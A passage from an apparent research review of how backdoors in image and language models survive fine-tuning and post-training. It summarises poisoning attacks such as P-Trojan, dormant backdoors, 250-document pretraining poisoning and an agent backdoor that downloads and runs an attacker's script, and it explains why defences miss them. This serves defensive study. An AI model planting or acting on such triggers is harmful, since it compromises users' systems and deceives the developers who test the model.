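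The learning rate made the biggest difference. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero for every attack, but it also cut final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. Zero survivability means that the ASR was below 50% after the first update, not that the backdoor had vanished. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and brought it back down to zero within each update also cut survivability to zero in most cases, and accuracy ended at 91%. Raising the number of passes per update from five to 20 had much less effect.

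Several other things changed how long the backdoors lasted:

- Backdoors planted in the original training usually outlasted those planted in a later update.
- Larger changes in the clean data made the model forget faster.
- More visible triggers lasted longer, and WaNet's faint warping had the shortest life of the three.

An attacker who hides a trigger from human reviewers may therefore pay for it in durability.

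The effect of the poison rate was a surprise. Li and colleagues had proved that, for a simple kind of model, the number of clean training steps needed to get within a distance ε of the backdoor-free weights is at most about

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

where α is the poison rate and the other symbols describe how sharply the poisoned and clean losses curve. If σ_p and σ_b are equal, doubling the poison doubles the number of steps. In the experiments, more poison did help the backdoor last at first. Beyond a certain rate, however, survivability fell, and eventually it reached zero for every attack. The proof assumes a loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that clean training reaches from any starting position. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and nothing in the proof rules out that some of them keep the backdoor.

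A backdoor also becomes harder to detect as it fades. Neural Cleanse gave the original BadNets models an average anomaly score of 3.13, above its threshold of 2, but only 1.00 after one clean update. The score fell from 3.35 to 1.52 for the blended trigger and from 2.44 to 0.87 for WaNet. The method searched for a change that works on 99% of images, and the weakened backdoors no longer worked that often. When Li and colleagues lowered this requirement to 50%, the average score of clean models rose to 2.27, which would cause frequent false alarms. Inspecting a downloaded model for an ordinary backdoor is therefore more likely to work before fine-tuning.

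Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, gives the clearest example of settings deciding the answer. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that works through a problem in lists of numbers, with no written reasoning. The attacker was a malicious trainer, who wrote a specially optimised representation of the trigger into the model. Parekh then fine-tuned the model on 9,000 clean examples for 25 passes and tested it on 100 inputs. The table shows the final ASR:

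| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in all nine cases. Someone who tried only the first two learning rates would have concluded that fine-tuning has no effect on this backdoor, while the bottom right setting alone would have made it look easy to remove. Parekh used the middle rate to plant the backdoor.

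The bottom row is odd because more of the backdoor survived with a little weight decay than with none. A hundred test inputs are enough to show that 33% and 69% really differ for those two models. But if each figure comes from a single training run, another run might give a different order.

Weight decay probably didn't erase the backdoor simply by shrinking it. In a common version of the method, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If the fine-tuning used batches of 32 examples, as the attack did, 25 passes come to about 7,000 steps. At the strongest setting, the total shrinkage would then be

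(1 − 0.0001 × 0.1)^7000 ≈ 0.93

The higher learning rate probably moved the weights far enough to disrupt the rule, and the decay affected where they ended up. A loss of 7% is hardly enough to take a backdoor from 100% to zero.

Which layers the user trains can matter as much as the learning rate. In prompt tuning, the user leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra parameters that adapt it to a task. One common version trains about 0.01% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a language model, using a backdoor that makes the trigger produce a fixed internal representation whatever the later task. They adapted the model to sort news articles into four categories and varied the number of training examples. As the training set grew, the ASR fell steadily with full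 fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt tuning.

Wei and colleagues also examined how the models trained on 6,000 articles represented triggered articles. After prompt tuning, the representations were still close to the one the attacker had chosen, but after full fine-tuning they were far from it. This comparison covers one attack on one model, but the difference is easy to explain, because prompt tuning leaves the model's original weights unchanged and so can't overwrite the backdoor in them.

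### Why clean training may leave the rule alone

Frozen layers are the simplest cause of persistence. Latent Backdoor, an attack from 2019, gives triggered images the same internal features as the target class in the layers that users typically freeze. Even if the later layers are entirely new, they receive features that look like the target class and classify the images accordingly. But Jin and colleagues note that the attack success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes every layer.

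A backdoor can also survive in layers that do change, because clean data may never contradict it. The linear model from earlier sections shows why. There, the trigger's push towards the target class was b = (w_t − w_s) · Δ. A training step on a clean image x changes w_t − w_s by some multiple c of x, so the push becomes

b + c(x · Δ)

If clean images have nothing in common with the trigger, x · Δ is zero, and b stays the same however long training continues. The multiple c is also close to zero for any image the model already classifies confidently. Clean data that resembles the original training data therefore changes little, while unfamiliar data or a higher learning rate produces larger changes. This fits what Li and colleagues observed. In a deep network, the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so clean training usually changes the rule at least slightly.

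Data that does contradict the rule can be far more effective. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave the victim clean, correctly labeled copies of the images the attacker had poisoned. With none of the 919 images in the victim's data, the flip rate (the stricter alternative to ASR) was 99.6%. With a quarter or half of them, it averaged just under 50% but varied enormously between runs. With three-quarters it fell to 6.4%, and with all of them it was zero. The trigger was very faint, so each clean copy was almost identical to its poisoned version but had the opposite label. This is probably why the clean copies worked so well. A real defender is unlikely to have the attacker's images, and Jin and colleagues assume in their main attack that she has none of them.

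### Weights that clean training seldom changes

Networks have far more weights than any one task needs, and some hardly change during later training. An attacker who stores the backdoor in those weights can expect it to last longer. Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, applies this idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending changes to its weights. The attacker avoids the weights that honest participants change most, so that their later updates overwrite less of the backdoor.

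In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) measured how unevenly neurons change during continual learning, in which one model is trained on a series of tasks while trying to preserve its earlier skills. Some methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and others replay old examples. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons that were important for it and 200 at random, and tracked both groups through the other four tasks. The important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36.

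They suggest that this happens because different tasks rely on mostly different neurons. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4%. A backdoor tied to the neurons that matter for its own task should therefore be fairly safe from training on later tasks. Guo and colleagues built two attacks on this principle and report high success rates across six continual-learning methods.

The same paper shows that ordinary backdoors don't get this protection automatically. Three standard backdoors planted during the first task all failed after two or three more tasks. Maps of which parts of an image most influenced the network showed that influence shifting from the trigger to ordinary features such as a dog's face. The measurements of stable neurons also come from a training method designed to prevent forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such safeguard, so important neurons may well change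 more under it.

### When clean training reinforces the backdoor

Clean training can do more than spare a backdoor. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean task's loss, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and let g_b be the same for the backdoor. Training moves the weights against g_c. A small step of size η then changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η(g_b · g_c) = −η‖g_b‖‖g_c‖ cos(g_b, g_c)

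If both gradients have length 1, η is 0.1, and the cosine between the gradients is 0.6, a fine-tuning step lowers the backdoor's loss by 0.06. The step strengthens the backdoor while improving the clean task. If the cosine were −0.6, the step would weaken the backdoor, raising its loss by 0.06.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used this idea in an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker searches for a trigger that makes the two gradients point in similar directions, then plants it by training the model on poisoned examples. For an ordinary trigger made of rare words, the cosine was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning on the same task reduced the ASR from 100% to 70%. For the P-Trojan trigger, the cosine was 0.60, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

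Cui and colleagues describe the rare-word gradients as conflicting, but 0.20 is still positive. By the formula above, clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too. The formula holds only for small steps, however. For a total change of size D in the weights, they derive a limit of the form

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)D² − vGD cos(g_b, g_c)

where β, v and G are constants. As D grows, the squared term takes over. The limit rules out any weakening of the backdoor only while D is at most 2vG cos(g_b, g_c)/β, which is three times as far at a cosine of 0.60 as at 0.20. This would explain the results, though it doesn't prove the explanation. The researchers measured the cosine using the last layer's representations and not the full set of weights, and gradients change as training goes on.

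The main experiments planted backdoors in a sentiment-classification task and made the model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared. A simulated user then fine-tuned on clean sentiment data, followed by maths problems and programming tasks with some clean sentiment examples mixed in. The table shows the ASR before fine-tuning, after the first stage and after the second:

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
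|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Words optimised only to plant the backdoor | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct weight editing (BadEdit) | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The second row is a useful control because those triggers were optimised too. Optimising a trigger to work well at release evidently doesn't make it last. Cui and colleagues score persistence by dividing the final ASR by the initial one. A weakness of this method is that BadEdit scores 98% or 100% even though it works only about half the time.

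Users who try to preserve a model's skills can also preserve its backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the sentiment examples out of the second stage, P-Trojan's ASR on the Qwen model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. Including the examples kept the ASR at 100% and accuracy at 88%. Freezing part of the model kept the ASR at 100% and accuracy at 95%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, compared with about 46% without freezing. Reversing the order of the two stages made almost no difference to the backdoor.

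P-Trojan did leave one visible sign, which was lower accuracy in maths. After both stages, the Qwen model solved 41% of the maths problems, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor. A user who had such a model for comparison could have noticed the gap. But when the order of the stages was reversed, the backdoored model solved 58%, so lower accuracy isn't a reliable warning. All the models were small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

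In Cui and colleagues' threat model, a malicious supplier fine-tunes the model before releasing it. But ordinary training on poisoned examples implants the backdoor, so an attacker who can only poison the training data might be able to use the same kind of trigger if they know which public model the victim will start from. Cui and colleagues didn't test this.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning wakes up

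Fine-tuning activates a dormant backdoor, so users complete the attack when they train the model on their own clean data. Inspecting the downloaded model before fine-tuning can't reveal the backdoor behaviour, because it isn't there yet.

Earlier attacks needed favourable conditions to survive fine-tuning. According to Jin and colleagues, Hibernated Backdoor and Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB) assume that the user's task is similar to the one the model was pretrained on, and Latent Backdoor and NeuBA assume that some layers stay frozen. Their own attack on image encoders, Poison-then-Hide, is meant to work even when the user fine-tunes every layer for a very different task. The attacker chooses a trigger to work on simulated fine-tuned models, then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the user's likely task. Before release, the attacker suppresses the encoder's response to the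 trigger.

The headline result is an ASR of up to 97% after clean fine-tuning of the whole model, but the comparison with older methods is more informative:

| Attack | House numbers, 10 classes | Aerial scenes, 45 classes | Tissue images, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide, before fine-tuning | 7.2% | 0.01% | 57.6% |
| Poison-then-Hide, after | 54.1% | 87.1% | 97.8% |
| FAB, after | 52.3% | 22.4% | 97.4% |
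| Hibernated Backdoor, after | 53.8% | 12.3% | 97.3% |
| Latent Backdoor, after | not reported | 2.3% | 50.7% |

The highest figure comes from the tissue images, where two older attacks did equally well. Latent Backdoor's 50.7% there probably means the trigger did nothing, since about half the images already belong to the target class. On house numbers, Poison-then-Hide was barely ahead of the others. Its largest lead was on the aerial scenes, where the ASR went from almost zero to 87.1%, while the best older method in the table reached 22.4%. Those results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network. With CLIP as the encoder, Poison-then-Hide reached 60.4% on the same scenes.

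Teaching the encoder the user's task seems to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. During poisoning, the model learned the backdoor long before it learned to classify aerial scenes, which let Jin and colleagues save versions with similar backdoors but different clean accuracy. The versions with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. Jin and colleagues suggest that learning the task and the backdoor together ties the backdoor to features that fine-tuning preserves. Learning the task is not enough, though, because Hibernated Backdoor also reached 68% accuracy on the aerial scenes before fine-tuning and still failed. Replacing the optimised trigger with random noise or a wave pattern made Poison-then-Hide fail as well.

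The attacker therefore has to anticipate the task and the target class well enough to collect similar data, though the match doesn't have to be exact. When the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of aerial scenes and the victim used another, the flip rate was 87.5% with ResNet-50 and 48.9% with CLIP. But an encoder prepared with photographs of house numbers had a flip rate of 45.2% when the victim fine-tuned it on house numbers and 0.04% when she fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes and differ only in the style of the pictures.

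Giving the victim much more data than the attacker didn't remove the backdoor. When the attacker had 3,000 house-number images and the victim had about 200 times as many, the ASR was still 55.3%. An attacker who guesses the task correctly apparently doesn't need much data.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on the ResNet-50 models for aerial scenes. Several methods that change the model looked better before the user fine-tuned it again:

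| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | Flagged none of five dormant models and one of five active ones, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger for the encoder | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean images | ASR of 20.1% with accuracy down to 61.7%; ASR of 47.6% after more fine-tuning |
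| MIMIC | Trains the encoder to imitate a reference encoder | ASR below 4%, then between 6.7% and 47.5% after more fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains with correct labels | ASR of 99.9% with accuracy down to 62.0%; ASR of 81.5% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious inputs | Rejected 79% of clean images, and the trigger worked on 95.6% of the inputs it kept |
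| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut the ASR to 2.2%, with accuracy at 95.1% |

CLIP-Inspector succeeded, but it works only on CLIP and was tested on only five models. The rebounds are a more general warning, because MIMIC would have seemed to remove the backdoor to anyone who measured the ASR only right after the repair. The lowest rebound, to 6.7%, came from repairing an already fine-tuned model with a truly clean encoder as the reference, which many users don't have.

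### An attack that claims not to need the task

Li, Wang and colleagues (not the team that defined survivability) say in *Dormant Backdoor* that their attack needs no knowledge of the user's task. The attacker simulates fine-tuning on ImageNet and looks for a backdoor that the simulated training activates. They reason that fine-tuning changes a model in similar ways whatever the data. They tested the attack with CLIP on five other datasets, including pets, flowers and food. On all five, the ASR was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards.

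The attack also worked under a range of settings. In one test on a dataset of everyday objects, the attacker prepared the backdoor with half of the classes and the victim used the other half. The ASR was 96.5% after full fine-tuning and 94.1% after prompt tuning. It was 95.7% with a learning rate ten times the usual one, and 99.1% after 50 passes through the data.

Other backdoors also survived this test, in which the victim fine-tuned on only 16 images per class, so these figures are less decisive than they look. When Li and colleagues removed the simulated fine-tuning from their method, their backdoor was active from the start, with an ASR of 85.0%, and still had an ASR of 94.3% after the victim's training. In the same test, BadCLIP, an older attack that isn't dormant, had an ASR of 98.9% after fine-tuning, and even BadNets had 78.5%. The same light fine-tuning removed much more when the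 attacker had prepared the backdoor with ImageNet alone. On the same objects, BadNets then fell from 91.2% to 4.5% and a blended trigger from nearly 100% to 28.7%, although BadCLIP still had 98.1%. The tests of different settings therefore used the case in which it was easier for a backdoor to survive. Jin and colleagues used far more data, and neither group tested the other's attack.

The experiments also don't fully support the claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task. The target was the first class in each of the victim's datasets, and an attacker who knew nothing about those datasets couldn't have named it. Li and colleagues argue that a concept such as "dog" has a similar representation across datasets, so an attacker could perhaps target a common concept and hope that the user's task includes it. This still requires less of the attacker than collecting data for a particular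 task.

All seven defences that Li and colleagues tried failed to detect the attack. They attribute this to the fact that the defences assume a backdoor is already active before fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about whether inspecting the model after fine-tuning would work. Their plots suggest that this later inspection would reveal more. Before fine-tuning, triggered images lay among clean images of their true classes, but afterwards they formed a single tight cluster.

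## Backdoors in language models from pretraining to deployment

A language model built from scratch goes through at least three or four rounds of training before anyone uses it, compared with the one or two that fine-tuning a downloaded model usually adds. A backdoor introduced in the first round has to survive all the later ones, and experimental results differ sharply on whether backdoors persist. In one experiment, a backdoor from pretraining still worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the finished model. In another, clean preference training cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to almost zero.

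### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla ratio, is 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 80 billion tokens for a model with 4 billion parameters. The resulting base model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and training makes those responses more likely.

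Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for each pair is

−log σ(β[log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, q₊ and q₋ are the same probabilities before this stage, and β is a constant. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Unlike SFT, DPO therefore directly penalises examples of bad behaviour. An older method trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses the PPO algorithm to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

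Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems or shell commands. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

Pretraining is the easiest stage for an outsider to poison, because anyone can publish text on the web. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia before a scheduled copy is made. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of one open pretraining dataset, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of that dataset through Wikipedia alone.

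### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining attacks

Interest in the question grew with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the trigger appeared. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues wrote that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

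Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors through a whole stage of malicious fine-tuning. A poison-only attacker who publishes web pages has much less influence over training, so the experiment didn't show whether such an attacker could plant similar backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through later training. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model read 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization on clean data. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in the formats of five other models, since an attacker wouldn't know the victim's format. They counted an attack as persistent if, after all this training, the poisoned models still behaved measurably differently from unpoisoned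 ones.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish when the trigger appears | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears | Did not measurably persist |
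| Belief manipulation (no trigger) | Favour a chosen product or a false fact | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The jailbreak, the attack most like those in *Sleeper Agents*, did not consistently increase unsafe answers, as measured by a safety classifier. But the trigger often made the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual training for their type, may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. If so, safety training may not be the only reason unsafe answers did not consistently increase.

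The denial-of-service attack, which makes the model output gibberish, needs far less poisoned data. It clearly persisted with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, and poisoning 0.01% worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%.

### 250 documents, and what clean training did next

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be the wrong measure of an attacker's effort, because larger models train on more text, so the same percentage requires more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

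The backdoor again made the model write gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to implant it, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rather than by attack success rate (ASR). The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. They measured this at the end of pretraining, with no post-training, so the finding covers how much poison it takes to plant a simple backdoor but not whether that backdoor would reach a deployed model.

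Researchers planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that made it switch from English to German. They added the backdoor partway through pretraining, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single early measurement would have ranked their durability wrongly.

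In a related run, just after poisoning, the model also responded to some strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed these responses, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A defender who tries approximate triggers may therefore have a better chance of detecting the backdoor soon after poisoning than later.

Clean post-training was more effective:

- Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak at the start of fine-tuning in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After 100,000 clean examples of harmless requests, the ASR was close to zero.
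- They planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, then trained it to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30%, though not to zero.
- The same kind of training, with up to 2,000 examples, brought the ASR in Pythia almost to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions.

The last two treatments were stand-ins for safety training. German answers represented harmful ones, and the clean examples demonstrated the desired behavior.

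### A backdoor that survives all the way to an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, including Yiming Zhang, who led the 2024 study, is the most complete test so far. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing shell commands. This post-training consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about the command line; DPO on 9,369 pairs of safety responses; and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

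The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could lead to almost any action on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on the target company's computers.

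The table gives the ASR, averaged over three training runs, when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose. The attack counts as successful on a prompt if the agent writes the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
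| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the backdoor more effective. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model can't act on what it has learned about the trigger until SFT teaches it the chat format used in the tests. As with dormant backdoors, a low attack success rate before fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

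The averages hide large differences between runs. With the file path trigger, final ASR ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest model. The largest model also responded about equally often to file paths from the poisoned documents and to unseen ones, so it had learned the general pattern.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After GRPO, they got the first part of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. Poisoned agents never wrote the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. Unpoisoned agents never wrote it even when the trigger was present.

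Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the kind of request rather than the trigger. The test prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer to those. The rare-string prompts deliberately excluded such requests. Hu and colleagues found almost no malicious commands when they removed the trigger from the rare-string prompts, but they don't report the same check for the setup requests.

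### Stating the rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues also made poisoned documents that demonstrated the attack through imitation chats, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These demonstrations worked far worse than plain statements, even though they much more closely resemble the situation the attacker is aiming for. At 4 billion parameters, the final ASR for the file path was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with plain statements. For the rare string, it was 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with plain statements.

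They propose that demonstrations teach a way of responding in chats, which clean chats later overwrite. Statements, in their view, teach something closer to a fact about which response should follow the trigger, and nothing in clean post-training corrects it. This fits earlier work in which models acted on facts learned from synthetic documents. But the statements came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety may explain part of the difference.

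A backdoor taught through demonstrations can last when the behaviour is simple, as it did in the gibberish attack of 2024. A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts in web text would miss the more effective kind of poison, which can look like a routine technical note.

### What one success in 32 attempts means

If an agent has the same probability p of writing the command on every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

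1 − (1 − p)³²

An ASR of 92.7% would then require a p of only about 8%. Hu and colleagues also report the share of single attempts that succeeded, which was much higher, at 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after GRPO. The table compares the two for the finished agents:

| Model and trigger | At least one success in 32 | Single-attempt rate if all prompts were alike | Measured single-attempt rate |
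|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The prompts clearly differ in how often they succeed. About 7% never succeeded in 32 attempts, whereas practically all of them would have succeeded at least once if each had a 50.9% chance per attempt. Other prompts must have succeeded on most attempts.

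Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts is reasonable when the attacker gets many chances, since an agent may meet the trigger over many steps and users. The single-attempt rate is better for comparison with other papers, most of which use one response per prompt. It also matters for testing a suspected trigger, because at a rate of 1.8%, a tester who tries the trigger once on each of 20 prompts has about a 70% chance of never seeing the backdoor activate.

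### Clean preference training that suppresses a backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found much less persistence. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model should refuse a harmful request. Adding a trigger to 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) and replacing the refusals with harmful answers gave an attack success rate of over 90%. The model still refused almost every harmful request without the trigger.

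Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. Most of the DPO runs started from a weaker backdoor, with only 0.5% of the refusals poisoned. But in the smallest model, the ASR after clean DPO was 0% even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training had only deactivated the backdoor. Their main evidence comes from poisoning two training stages with the same trigger. For PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on its own, but combining it with the poisoned SFT data produced a strong attack in the larger models. The smallest model resisted the combined attack.

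This shows that two weak attacks can add up to a strong one, and that checking each stage separately can be misleading. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor survives clean training, because the preference data in the combined attack was poisoned from the start, and the model never went through clean preference training in between. In another experiment, they poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then poisoned the PPO stage. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor and the later poison couldn't bring it back, so DPO, at least, seems to have mostly removed it.

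The DPO attack depended less on poisoned refusals. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and no refusals gave an ASR of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusals gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of altered examples may differ.

### Why the results differ

The stage at which the poison enters doesn't by itself determine whether a backdoor persists. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining and Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT, which may explain their different results if a rule learned earlier is more deeply embedded. But the 2024 jailbreak also entered during pretraining and didn't persist, while backdoors that enter later sometimes do. In *Kerkoporta*, a backdoor planted in a coding model by fine-tuning had an ASR of 94.8% at first and 96.2% after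 twelve steps of clean GRPO. Twelve steps is very little training, but it repaired the damage that the poisoning had done to the model's ordinary performance, which removed a warning sign.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a scenario in which a malicious supplier's coding models had an ASR of 100% on release. After 3,000 steps of clean SFT, the ASR was 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Like those of Hu and colleagues, these backdoors were in place before any of the developer's post-training, but SFT still removed most of their effect, so the stage at which a backdoor is inserted can't alone explain the results.

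A better explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the clean data covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes. The preference data of Sanderson and colleagues consisted of potentially harmful conversations, with the less harmful response usually preferred. DPO on such data directly trains the model not to comply with harmful requests, which is the behaviour the trigger was meant to cause. The safety data used against the 2024 jailbreak came from the same collection.

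Hu and colleagues used that collection too, but its rejected responses are harmful chat answers and presumably don't include the attacker's command, so DPO didn't train the model against it and the ASR hardly changed. The gibberish and context-extraction attacks also produced behaviour that ordinary safety data doesn't address. The results of Souly and colleagues fit this explanation, since about 100 relevant examples removed much of the backdoor's effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

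Coverage doesn't fully determine whether clean training removes a backdoor either. Training on harmless requests alone eventually removed the jailbreak from Llama, although it took up to 100,000 of them. The clean data of Zhan and colleagues covered the same kind of software task as the backdoor, yet left an ASR of up to 20%. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training, as with the gradient-based attacks on fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the ASR of their 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning.

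The measure matters less for the main disagreement, because even with single attempts, Hu and colleagues' largest model had an ASR of 50.9% for the file path, which is far from zero. It matters a great deal for the rare string. Sanderson and colleagues tested 250 triggered prompts, and a backdoor that works on 1.8% of attempts would produce only four or five successes in that many. One team could fairly describe that as near zero, while another reports an ASR of 10.5% and calls the backdoor persistent.

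The coverage of the clean data looks like the most important factor, but the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. No study has planted the same backdoor at several stages and then varied only the clean data.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

In most of these experiments, reinforcement learning left the ASR roughly unchanged. This makes sense because GRPO learns only from what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model doesn't show the backdoored behaviour, so GRPO can't discourage it.

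Small rises are hard to interpret. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of only six prompts out of 100. They note that Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise under PPO in one configuration and considered both chance and better coding ability as explanations.

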